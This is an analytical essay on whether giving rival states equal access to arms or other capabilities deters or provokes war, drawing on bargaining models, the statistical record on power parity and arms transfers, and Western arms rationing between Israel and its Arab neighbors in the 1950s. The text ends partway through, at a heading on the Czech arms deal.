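# Does giving rivals equal access to powerful capabilities prevent conflict or fuel it?

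## What equal access means, and why theories disagree about it

When two rivals want a capability that a third party controls, the third party can supply both, one or neither. The supplier might be a great power selling fighter aircraft, a state with nuclear know-how or a company with an AI model, and the rivals might be states, armed groups or firms. Under symmetric access, both rivals get the same capability, or the same right to obtain it. Its defenders expect that neither rival will be able to attack or bully the other at little risk to itself. Its critics expect it to embolden whichever rival has most to gain from upsetting the existing settlement, and to leave both sides better armed if fighting starts anyway. Political scientists have debated versions of this question for decades, mostly about states and armies, without resolving it.

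Part of the trouble is that "equal" and "stable" are both loose words.

Rivals who receive identical packages often remain unequal in strength. Suppose one army has 1,000 tanks, its neighbor has 200, and each receives 100 more. The ratio falls from five to one to a little under four to one. Parity, meaning rough equality in the rivals' strength, would take a very lopsided shipment. Even rivals with matched arsenals may not be equally able to use them, since one may have trained pilots and spare parts while the other has aircraft sitting in hangars. Miles Williams's online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* shows how crudely researchers measure power. Most use an index that averages a country's world share of military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, energy use, total population and urban population. Those are inputs, and Williams calls such measures proxies for power.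 He also describes a newer measure, by Carroll and Kenkel, which estimates the probability that country A would beat country B in a war. That probability is much closer to what the theories below are about, but a supplier can't work it out from a list of deliveries.

"Stable" can mean fewer wars, fewer small clashes, less spending on arms, or fewer deaths once fighting starts, and an arrangement can do well on one count and badly on another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described the safest nuclear world he could think of and conceded that violence below the nuclear threshold would still be a problem in it. (The stability-instability paradox is the stronger claim that mutual nuclear deterrence makes small clashes more likely.) Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that the likelihood of war, the burden of arming and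 the destructiveness of war don't always rise and fall together. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. When they have a moderate advantage, states have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do happen are larger, longer and more destructive. Trager ranks the moderate case worst. Two people could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same arms deliveries if one counts wars and the other counts deaths.

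### Does parity deter or tempt?

Balance-of-power theorists hold that parity deters conflict. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) lists Hans Morgenthau, Inis Claude, Arnold Wolfers, Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer among them. They reason that a state facing an equal keeps its demands modest, so an even balance restrains every state, including those that think of themselves as peace-loving. Wright expected a world of only two states to be very unstable unless the two were very nearly equal, or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

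A. F. K. Organski argued the reverse. Under preponderance, where one rival is much stronger than the other, the stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to try. Power transition theory, developed mainly by Organski and Jacek Kugler, applies this idea to changes in power over time. In this theory, a dominant state has shaped the international order to suit itself, and a rising challenger is dissatisfied with that order. The dangerous period comes as the challenger catches up, because it can now hope to win a war. Geoffrey Blainey also preferred preponderance, but for a different reason. He thought wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and a lopsided balance leaves less room for disagreement.

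A supplier who accepts balance-of-power theory should bring the weaker side up to parity. A supplier who accepts Organski's theory should instead preserve the stronger side's preponderance. In Williams's account of this policy, the supplier should also press the stronger side to offer a rising rival concessions in proportion to its growth.

Powell thinks each school explains half of the problem. If the stronger side's demand stays fixed, a weaker opponent is more likely to give in to it, which is Organski's point. But the stronger side will demand more as its advantage grows, and the opponent may well resist the larger demand, which is Wolfers's point. We can't tell by intuition which effect is bigger, and the statistical record, which the next section covers, hasn't settled it either.

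### The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance

Both arguments treat strength as a single quantity. Jervis explains why the kind of capability matters as well.

He starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size also put German colonies and trade at Britain's mercy, whatever the British intended. Two states can therefore end up arming against each other even if neither wants a war.

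The severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology both sides have. Jervis says the offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, each response in an arms race is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the race dies down. The second is whether a state does better to strike or wait with its existing forces. If striking is better, each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

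Parity can be safe or dangerous depending on what the rivals are equal in. Jervis makes this point against Wolfers in a footnote, arguing that a state that settles for rough equality to reassure its rival is assuming that the defense has the advantage. Two rivals can both relax if they have equal stocks of short-range air-defense missiles, but not if they have equal fleets of vulnerable bombers aimed at each other's airfields.

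It also matters whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis combines this with the offense-defense balance to get four possible worlds. The most dangerous is one where attack is easier and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because a state that only wants to be left alone has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor. The safest is one where defense is easier and the difference is visible. He thinks most of history comes closest to a mixed case, in which defense is easier but the same armies can attack or defend.

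Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European leaders thought the offense had a large advantage and expected a short war. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and Jervis remarks that leaders who had known this would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Stephen Van Evera, who worked on the same theory, came to see illusions of offense dominance as the more urgent problem, and admitted that their roots are obscure. A supplier can send only defensive hardware, but it has much less control over what the recipients believe about it.

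### The bargaining model, with numbers

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) begins by asking why two sides go to war instead of settling. Both lose something by fighting, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer.

In his model, two states, A and B, dispute a good worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and each side bears a cost. A won't accept a share smaller than *p* minus its cost of war, and B won't let A have a share larger than *p* plus B's cost. The shares in between form the bargaining range, the peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

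Suppose A holds 0.7 of the good and would win a war with probability 0.7, and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. If A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8, both sides do at least as well as they would by fighting. A's share of 0.7 is in that range, so neither side has a reason to attack, even though A is much stronger.

Now a supplier arms B until the two are equal, so *p* is 0.5. War is worth 0.4 to each of them, and the range moves to 0.4–0.6. But A still holds 0.7 and B holds 0.3. B expects 0.4 from a war, so equal arming has given it a reason to fight that it didn't have before.

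Suppose instead that A had held only 0.5 at the start, with the same military advantage. A would then have been the aggrieved party, because it expected 0.6 from war. The same shipment to B moves the range to 0.4–0.6, which now includes the existing division.

| A's share | A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Shares for A that keep the peace | Who would gain by fighting |
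|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6–0.8 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 0.5 (B armed) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6–0.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (B armed) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | Neither |

Powell concludes more generally that the danger comes from a mismatch between power and benefits. In his model, the states trade offers and counteroffers, and each is unsure how costly war would be for the other. The probability of war is zero when the division of power matches the division of the good, and it generally rises as the two diverge. If each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *q* is A's current share, the probability of war is |*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|² for gaps up to one half and a quarter for larger gaps. Arming B therefore raises the probability of war from zero to 0.16 in the first case and lowers it from 0.16 to zero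 in the second. The 0.16 depends on the assumption about costs, but the zero holds whenever neither state is risk-seeking. On this account, parity is safest only when the good is already split evenly, so the balance-of-power and preponderance schools are both wrong as general rules.

Other models give different answers, so this result is not conclusive. Powell reports that in an earlier model of Fearon's, where one state presents the other with a take-it-or-leave-it fait accompli, the balance of power has no effect on the chance of war. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman assumed that domestic politics fixes the size of each side's demand, and found war least likely when power is uneven. Powell's result depends on the rivals being able to adjust their demands as they bargain. His model also includes only two states and assumes their relative power stays fixed while they bargain.

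Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reach a related conclusion by distinguishing military power, a side's chance of winning a war, from political power, the share it gets in peacetime under existing institutions. In the simplest version of their model, nobody bargains, and each side either accepts its peacetime share or attacks. Only a side with less political than military power wants to attack, and the probability of war equals the gap between its military and political power. After the arming in the first case, B has 0.5 of the military power and 0.3 of the political power, so the probability of war is 0.2. This is a little higher than Powell's 0.16 because in Powell's model A can sometimes avoid war by making concessions to B.

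Herrera and colleagues then model rivals who consider the future. A war can change institutions as well as armies, so a patient side may be more willing to fight than a short-sighted one. In the model, wars are also more likely to drag on when political power is more unbalanced than military power and the under-represented side has the military edge. If this is right, a supplier who arms the weaker side creates this mismatch unless someone also revises the political terms.

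### Why the rivals don't just make a new deal

In the first case, A can hand over between 0.1 and 0.3 of the good, and both sides will do better than they would by fighting. Fearon shows that some such deal always exists under fairly weak assumptions. Equal arming therefore leads to war only if something stops the rivals from making the deal, and he finds two obstacles convincing.

One reason rivals may fight instead of settling is private information, combined with a motive to mislead. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake. A is unimpressed by B's new weapons and still puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B has trained with them and puts its chance at 0.6. A will insist on at least 0.6 of the stakes and B on at least 0.5, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought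 they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew far more about its own recent reforms and training, but it couldn't use that knowledge to get a better offer. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A supplier who publishes every weapons delivery can't fully solve this problem, because the deliveries don't reveal how well each army will use the weapons.

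Fearon himself questioned how much this explains. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when a rival refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of that in any crisis, and suggested that the difficulty of judging a complicated situation may be the more important source of disagreement.

Fearon's other obstacle is the commitment problem. With nobody to enforce agreements, a state can't bind itself to keep a deal it will later want to break. First-strike advantages create this problem. If the sides are at parity, with *p* at 0.5, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.6, attacking is worth 0.5 to either side after the costs of war. Each side then needs at least half the good to refrain from attacking, so the range of divisions both will accept shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to a single point. With any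 larger first-strike advantage no division holds, although both sides would still prefer one to war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are this large in real cases, even 1914. He thinks they more plausibly narrow the range and make the other problems harder to solve.

Fearon points out that some weapons that favor attackers can instead widen the bargaining range. These weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, without rewarding the side that moves first, so war becomes riskier for both sides.

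Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that conditions like Fearon's are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin landed heads. His caution seems to apply to the numbers above, which show which arming decisions add to the risk of war but are a poor guide to whether any one crisis will end in war.

### Preventive war

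In a preventive war, one side attacks now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. The same example shows how a supplier can provoke one. A holds 0.7 and would win a war with probability 0.7, but it learns that B will receive arms next year that lower this probability to 0.5. If A fights today, it can expect 0.6. If it waits, it will have to settle for between 0.4 and 0.6. B would gladly promise to leave A more than 0.6, but A has no reason to believe a promise that leaves B with less than 0.4, because B could get 0.4 by fighting once it is armed.

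The two sides in this story agree, correctly, about who is stronger today and who will be stronger next year, so Blainey's explanation of war doesn't apply. Fearon stresses that the declining state, here A, fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear an attack. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would be able to push harder in the Balkans. He thinks this worry made them more willing to take risks but did not cause the war by itself.

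Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one round by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. This rule applies to patient states; impatient ones care more about what B can hand over before the arms arrive. In the example, the surplus is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.2. The shift is also 0.2, exactly at the threshold, so the outcome depends on who makes the offers in next year's talks. If A makes them, it keeps 0.6 and has no reason to fight. If B makes them, as the rising state does in Fearon's version, A ends up with 0.4 and would rather fight now if it is patient enough.

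With a slightly larger delivery, A clearly does better by fighting now. If the new arms cut A's chance of winning to 0.4, B will be able to secure 0.5 by fighting, so A can expect at most 0.5 if it waits, compared with 0.6 from war today. The same would be true if each side lost half as much by fighting, because the surplus from avoiding war would drop to 0.1, well short of a 0.2 shift in the chance of winning.

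The problem arises only while rivals are moving toward parity. Identical shipments to both may barely change the odds, in which case A has no shrinking advantage to worry about, but shipments meant to bring the weaker side level change the odds by design. The danger depends on how far the odds shift in each round, so a supplier can presumably reduce it by spreading deliveries out. Fearon notes that the rising side may also have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European custom of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, as an example of this.

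Powell adds the price of weapons, which most of these models leave out. If keeping the peace means buying enough arms to deter the other side indefinitely, a state may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. That motive should be weaker where the supplier pays for the arms than where the rivals do.

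## What the statistics say about equal strength and war

In the models above, the risk of war depends on how much a rival's strength differs from its share of the benefits. Nobody has measured that gap across two centuries of history, so researchers have mostly tested the simpler question of whether equal states fight more often than unequal ones. Early findings conflicted. Powell cites Siverson and Tennefoss, who found an even distribution of power more stable, and Kim and Moul, who found one side's dominance more stable. Most of the later evidence favors Kim and Moul, but it has drawn some serious criticism, and very little of it concerns strength that came from a supplier.

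### How a dyadic study works

Most of these studies treat a pair of states, called a dyad, in a single year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1900 are one observation and in 1901 are another. For each observation, researchers record whether a conflict began that year, along with facts about the pair such as distance, alliances and relative strength. A regression then estimates how the chance of conflict varies with each fact, holding the others constant.

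Wars are rare, so many researchers also count militarized interstate disputes. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes the usual definition, which covers any deliberate threat, display or use of force by one government against another, so a naval show of force counts even if nobody fires. A factor that makes these disputes more common doesn't necessarily make wars more common.

Researchers also have to decide which pairs of countries to include, since some, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, had no realistic chance of fighting whatever their relative strength. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) includes only pairs that share a border or contain a major power. It counts only the first year of each dispute because the aim is to predict how conflicts start.

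Researchers usually measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Williams describes as a six-part average that includes soldiers, steel and population. The capability ratio is the stronger state's score divided by the weaker state's. Some researchers take the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, so parity is 0, a ten-to-one advantage is 1 and a hundred-to-one advantage is 2.

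The index has many critics. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a category mistake to read such a number as a state's overall ability to impose its will, because power has many dimensions and exists only in relation to someone else. The index can also miss the effects of arms supply. A gift of 100 fighter aircraft might transform a regional balance, but it wouldn't directly change any of the six indicators, except perhaps military spending if the recipient's accounts include it.

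### The evidence that parity is dangerous

Erich Weede (1976) compared neighboring Asian states between 1950 and 1969 and found that only an overwhelming advantage in power, of about ten to one, clearly kept the peace. If that holds more widely, a supplier who wants to keep the peace by favoring one side has to keep that side overwhelmingly stronger.

Stuart Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, extended the comparison to pairs of states all over the world from 1816 to 1965. He also found war less likely when one state was far stronger than the other, but this ranked fifth in importance among the conditions he studied, behind sharing a border, having no alliance, being economically undeveloped and being undemocratic.

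Bremer's sample includes many pairs of states with nothing to fight about. Daniel Geller (1993) looked only at enduring rivals, states with a long history of disputes, which are much more like the pairs that would worry a supplier. Across 456 of their disputes, war was about twice as likely when the two were equal or nearly equal in strength as when one was clearly stronger.

In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, Moul (2003) considers much of the earlier evidence poor because researchers mixed ordinary balances of power with nuclear standoffs, overlooked geography and alliances, and looked at each pair of states in isolation. After correcting these problems, he reports "very strong evidence" that roughly equal power encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. But great powers have rarely fought each other since 1816, so this result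 must rest on a small number of wars.

Organski and Kugler built power transition theory around the strongest states. In *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* (1995), Douglas Lemke extended it to weaker ones with a multiple hierarchy model, in which minor powers have local orders, each with a dominant state and potential challengers. *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996) also considers motive. It found that among major powers and some minor ones, war was more likely when the contenders reached parity and when the challenger's military buildup outpaced the dominant state's. On this reading, parity gives the challenger an opportunity, and the buildup shows that it is willing to use it. A state that receives its weapons as a gift has made no comparable sacrifice, so we can infer less about its intentions from its new strength.

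### Added power can outweigh the ratio

Two evenly matched superpowers have the same power ratio as two evenly matched microstates. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that ignoring this difference in size has distorted the whole debate. He borrows the gravity model from economics, in which trade between two countries is proportional to the product of their sizes and falls with distance (Hegre 2009, *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence*). He applies the model to conflict because larger and more powerful countries are better able to fight and have stronger incentives to do so. He argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in studies of pairs of countries. Chiba et al. (2014) similarly attribute the frequent conflicts of major powers to their greater capabilities, not to major-power status itself.

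Hegre still finds that countries of unequal power appear to fight each other less. But power itself raises the risk of conflict, and this effect is large enough that an increase in one country's power makes conflict more likely overall.

This implies that symmetric access can make conflict more likely. Suppose each doubling of either country's power multiplies the odds of conflict by *s*, and each doubling of the ratio between them divides the odds by *r*. Doubling the stronger side's power multiplies the odds by *s*/*r*. Doubling the weaker side's power narrows the ratio, so it raises the odds by a factor of *s* × *r*. Doubling both sides' power leaves the ratio unchanged and raises the odds by a factor of *s*².

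Hegre's conclusion about unilateral increases holds only if *s* is larger than *r*. Otherwise, strengthening the stronger side would reduce the risk. With invented values of 1.5 for *s* and 1.2 for *r*, doubling the stronger side's power multiplies the odds by 1.25, doubling the weaker side's by 1.8, and doubling both by 2.25. Doubling both adds the most risk whenever *s* is larger than *r*. Equal shipments, unlike equal percentage increases, also narrow the ratio. If tanks were all that mattered, giving 100 more to each of the two armies from the previous section, which have 1,000 and 200, would raise the odds by about 45 percent under these assumptions. Most of that increase would come from the added strength and only a little from the narrower ratio.

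I would expect a real shipment to have a smaller effect than this suggests.

Countries in Hegre's data mostly became powerful by growing, and growth brings new interests and commitments as well as new capabilities. A state that gets capabilities from a supplier becomes more able to fight, but it doesn't necessarily gain new interests or commitments to fight over.

### Does parity itself cause conflict?

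Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, accepts that parity and disputes are correlated but denies that one causes the other. He argues that relative capabilities change too little to explain why two countries clash in some years and not in others. A country that is much stronger than its neighbor today was usually much stronger decades ago.

Gibler suggests that both parity and conflict come from the way states enter the international system. They tend to arrive in geographic clusters, as the Spanish American republics did in the early nineteenth century. Neighbors that start out together develop under similar conditions, so they end up with similar capabilities, and they may also have unsettled borders to fight over. When Gibler controls for any one of several proxies for the conditions of entry, the statistical relationship between parity and the onset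 of disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears. He finds no relationship between parity and war in the same period, and notes that most wars pit unequal states or coalitions against each other.

Gibler's findings don't directly refute Geller's, because Geller asked which disputes between rivals turn into wars, not which pairs of states have disputes. Gibler's findings are harder to reconcile with Moul's, although Moul studied only great powers. If Gibler is right, a supplier can't infer much danger from the old correlation between equal strength and war, since arming a weaker state doesn't recreate the conditions in which new neighbors form. But his argument also means the historical record contains few of the abrupt changes in relative strength that a supplier can cause.

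Other critics question whether the usual ratio identifies parity correctly. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) says scholars still disagree on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes, and faults them for forgetting the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's usable power as it operates farther from home. Suppose power halves every 500 kilometers. A state with four times its rival's strength would then only equal it in a fight 1,000 kilometers away, on the rival's border. Two states with identical armies would be equal only at the midpoint between them. Transport aircraft and long-range missiles reduce this loss of power over distance, so giving both rivals the same ones would most help the side that has to fight far from home.

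Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, argues that the chance of conflict between roughly equal rivals depends on how uncertain they are about the costs of fighting. Giving both sides the same amount of an unfamiliar weapon could plausibly increase that uncertainty, even if their relative strength stays the same.

### When the pair spends more

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, come closest to testing what happens when both rivals arm. They add up the two countries' military spending in each pair and ask whether conflict becomes more or less likely over the next 20 years. They include only pairs that had at least one conflict between 1948 and 2023, and they compare each pair with itself at other times to remove the effect of permanent features such as a shared border.

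There is no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries at any point in those 20 years. When indirect conflict is included, such as one country backing the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in joint spending is associated with a probability of conflict about 5 percent lower ten years later, with no sign of escalation in the short run. That is a small change in absolute terms, because the average probability in any year is only about 2 percent. The sample is also small, with at most 61 conflicts, of which 40 are direct conflicts with usable spending data, so a real effect on direct conflict could easily go undetected.

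Joint spending is also an imperfect measure of symmetric access, because the total rises by the same amount whether only one country spends an extra $10 billion or both rivals spend an extra $5 billion each.

This result seems to conflict with Hegre's, perhaps only because the two involve different comparisons. A pattern based on size probably reflects, in large part, lasting differences between large and small countries, which Benmelech and Monteiro remove. In their separate analysis of individual countries, a 12 percent increase in spending is associated with a 3.6 percent lower long-run probability of conflict for democracies and a 0.84 percent higher one for autocracies. Most of those conflicts are civil wars, so the contrast is only weak evidence about rival states.

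Their evidence on deaths is less encouraging. When the participants in a conflict raise their combined spending by 12 percent, annual battle deaths rise by 1.8 percent. A country that spends more loses fewer of its own people, so its opponents suffer many of the deaths. Arming both sides could therefore slightly reduce the number of conflicts while making the remaining ones deadlier, the kind of trade-off Trager warned about.

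### Weapons from outside

David Kinsella studied imported weapons rather than total military spending, which also includes wages, pensions and locally made equipment. In *Stability and Instability in Third World Security Complexes*, a 2002 conference paper, he examined conflict from the end of the Second World War to the early 1990s within security complexes, groups of nearby states whose security problems are closely connected. He found that arms transfers "almost uniformly contributed to subsequent instability" across these regions. If the weapons had mainly reinforced deterrence, they should have made these regions more stable.

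Who supplied the weapons also seems to have mattered. In *Arms Transfers, Dependence, and Regional Stability*, Kinsella (1999) first tried to predict the effects of arms from the structure of each region, but the evidence didn't support those predictions. Predictions based on the supplier did better, with Soviet weapons more destabilizing than American ones. His explanation is that a Soviet shipment implied political support from a power that wanted to revise the existing order, while the United States generally wanted to preserve it.

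His earlier Yale study, *In the shadow of giants*, found more mixed results across four rivalries. Soviet arms to Egypt and Syria tended to worsen the Arab-Israeli rivalry, while American arms to Iran seemed to restrain its rivalry with Iraq. The statistics revealed little about India and Pakistan or about Ethiopia and Somalia. In the Middle East and the Persian Gulf, each superpower also shipped arms partly in reaction to the other's shipments.

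It isn't clear that Soviet supply in particular made the difference. Egypt and Syria wanted to recover territory they had lost in 1967, and American weapons might have encouraged them just as much. In the bargaining model's terms, Moscow was arming states already aggrieved by their share of the benefits. Either explanation weakens the case that matching rivals' weapons is enough to prevent war, since two rivals can receive equivalent weapons and very different political backing.

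Kinsella also investigated whether a recipient's dependence on its supplier restrains it. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, reasoned that weapons embolden a state, but that a state with only one or a few suppliers has to worry about a cutoff in a crisis. A simplified version of his model is:

conflict = *a* + *b* × arms − *c* × arms × dependence

Each extra unit of arms changes a state's conflict score by *b* − *c* × dependence. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.8, an extra unit adds 1 to the score of a state with no dependence and 0.2 to the score of a state with the maximum dependence of 1.

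He tested the idea on nine states in enduring rivalries during the Cold War. For some of them, arms encouraged more conflictual policies and dependence tempered the effect. Realistic predictions were for changes of 5–25 percent of average conflict levels. In the wider test in his 1999 paper, only 12 of 86 countries showed both the emboldening effect of arms and the restraining effect of dependence, and with that many separate tests, a few of the 12 could be due to chance. A supplier who arms both sides may gain some control over both, but the evidence doesn't justify counting on it, especially if either side can buy elsewhere.

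### Weapons that favor the attacker

Most of this research counts bombers and air-defense missiles the same way, as added strength. Jervis expected them to have very different effects, with war more likely when technology favors the offense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) tested that expectation against the European record.

He first distinguishes the balance of power from the offense-defense balance, two things historians often conflate. The balance of power changed when Germany learned to use tanks before its neighbors did. Whether tanks favor the offense depends on what happens when every side has them and uses them well. Equal access can take away one side's head start, which makes the offense-defense balance even more important.

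Classifying individual weapons is hopeless, in Fearon's view, because their effects depend on doctrine, terrain and the other weapons around them. He looks at the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition with few decisive battles indicate that the defense had the advantage, and short, decisive wars indicate that the offense did. By this standard, the offense was stronger in the century after Napoleon than in the age of sieges and fortresses before the French Revolution. Jervis's theory would predict more war in the later period. Fearon found much less, using Jack Levy's data on wars with great powers on both sides:

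| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length in years | 6 | 0.4 |
| Average battle deaths per war | 228,000 | 112,750 |
| Median battle deaths per war | 50,500 | 107,000 |

Some of his other evidence does support Jervis. Of 67 interstate wars since 1815, 59 were between states that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance favors the defender. Nuclear weapons, which make conquering a nuclear power almost unthinkable, have coincided with a long peace between the major powers. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, and great-power wars had been getting rarer for centuries before 1945.

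Fearon explains the peaceful nineteenth century using his point that some offensive weapons make war a bigger gamble. Suppose two states share a territory worth 1, and each values a share *x* at √*x*, so losing a piece hurts more than gaining one of the same size helps. If war ends in total victory or total defeat with equal probability, each state values war as much as a guaranteed share of 0.25, and any division between 0.25 and 0.75 keeps the peace. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each state with half are equally likely, war is less risky. Each state then values it as much as a guaranteed share of about 0.32, and only divisions between about 0.32 and 0.68 keep the peace.

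Rulers had more to lose from war after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no major-power monarch lost the throne to an enemy or a domestic revolt following a war. From 1815 to 1975, according to a study that Fearon cites, 44 percent of regimes that started a war and lost it were violently overthrown. Rulers also seem to have become more selective about the wars they started. Major powers won a little over half of the wars they started before 1800 and 73.6 percent of those they started in the nineteenth century.

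Four wars are a small sample, and much else changed between the two periods. Fearon mentions the diplomatic settlement at Vienna in 1815 and the decline of the divine right of kings. His measure also can't fully separate an advantage for the attacker from an increase in the stakes, since both make wars short and decisive. He doesn't think the gamble always deters war, because weapons that reward striking first make it more likely. Still, his evidence counts against a simple rule that equal access to offensive weapons must produce more wars.

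### Supplied parity and the choice of recipients

Nearly all the parity in the dyadic studies arose without a supplier's help, usually as populations and economies grew over decades, so the rivals had time to notice the change and revise their bargains. An arms delivery can change the odds within a year or two, fast enough to provoke a preventive war. A recipient may also depend on the supplier for spare parts. Kinsella saw that dependence as a restraint, but a state that expects a cutoff might instead fight while its aircraft can still fly. We therefore can't predict, even roughly, what a particular transfer will do from the historical association between parity and war.

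Studies of arms transfers have a different problem, because suppliers don't choose their customers at random. Suppose hostile pairs of states each have a 10 percent chance of fighting in a given year, and calmer pairs have a 1 percent chance. A supplier arms the hostile pairs but not the calmer ones, and the weapons deter enough fighting to lower the hostile pairs' risk to 8 percent. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that armed pairs fight eight times as often as unarmed ones, even though the weapons reduced the risk by a fifth.

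Benmelech and Monteiro compare each pair with itself over time, which removes the part of this bias that comes from permanent hostility but not the part that comes from rising hostility. A government that expects a war next year will order weapons this year, so the weapons will arrive before the fighting even if they did nothing to cause it. This reverse causation makes arms look more dangerous than they are, so Benmelech and Monteiro treat their estimates as upper bounds. The same bias is a bigger threat to Kinsella's conclusion, because he found that arms increase conflict, a pattern that anticipation of war could produce by itself.

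Selection can also work the other way. A cautious supplier might sell only to governments it trusts not to attack, and its weapons would then seem to reduce conflict. This could explain some of the difference between American and Soviet arms.

The choice of recipients may affect the size of the estimates as well as their direction. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* conjectures that results in this field change so much from one article to the next because the causes of conflict have tiny effects for the vast majority of pairs of countries, but large and stable effects where conflict is already likely. A supplier deciding whether to arm two enemies is usually dealing with a pair already prone to conflict, so an average across all pairs would understate the effect of a shipment, whether good or bad.

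## Israel and its neighbors: rationing arms, then arming both sides

An average across all countries is little guide to a hostile pair like Egypt and Israel, and outside suppliers have tried opposite policies on them. In the early 1950s, three Western governments agreed to keep arms scarce on both sides of the Arab-Israeli conflict. War broke out about a year after that arrangement collapsed. Since 1979, the United States has armed both countries heavily, and they haven't fought each other. But between the two periods they also signed a peace treaty that returned a large piece of territory to Egypt, so the contrast doesn't show that generous supply works better than rationing.

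### The Western suppliers' agreement

The United States, Britain and France issued the Tripartite Declaration on 25 May 1950 (Truman Library, 1950). They accepted that Israel and the Arab states all needed some arms for internal security, self-defense and the defense of the region, but they opposed an arms race. They reported that every state they supplied had assured them it planned no aggression. They promised that if any of these states prepared to violate a frontier or armistice line, they would "immediately take action" to prevent it.

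None of this commits them to equality. The closest thing to such a commitment appeared in a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, *Truman announces Big Three agreement on supplying arms*, which said the United States meant to keep a "rough balance of power" between Israel and the Arab states by exchanging information with Britain. France joined late. According to the notes to Webb's *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, the American secretary of state raised the idea with his French counterpart only a week before publication and caught him unprepared. Egypt, Syria and Israel welcomed the agreement, Lebanon was noncommittal and Iraq was skeptical.

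From June 1952 the three governments coordinated their sales through a Near East Arms Coordinating Committee. According to a note to a telegram by Davis, the American ambassador to Israel, the committee considered a British proposal that September to offer 14 jets to Israel, Syria, Lebanon and Iraq. The Americans didn't object, citing the situation in the region and Britain's economic problems.

Economic problems affected who could buy arms. In British Cabinet notes from October 1952, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Britain-Israel Relations* (1952), Prime Minister Winston Churchill worries that selling jets to Egypt would give it a three-to-one advantage over Israel. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden wants to help Egypt's new leader. Another minister wants to sell as many aircraft as possible to keep the industry alive, and suggests restoring the balance by selling more to Israel.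 Eden answers that Israel can't pay. Giving both countries an equal right to buy would still have left them unequally armed, because only Egypt had the money.

Levey judges in *Tripartite Declaration (1950)* that the committee nevertheless worked reasonably well for more than three years. The United States sold almost nothing in the region, while Britain and France competed fiercely for customers. Both sometimes withheld arms, but mainly to protect their own regional interests when a buyer threatened them, not to keep the rivals evenly armed.

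The suppliers also had trouble deciding which states should balance each other. An American policy paper from early 1956, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Arab-Israeli Dispute*, describes the existing practice as balancing Israel, with 1.5 million people, against six Arab states combined, with 40 million. The Arabs found this unacceptable. Israel would be far stronger than Egypt if it could match all six states, but would face a much stronger coalition if it could match only Egypt, so no shipment could have given both sides what they regarded as parity.

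### The Czech arms deal

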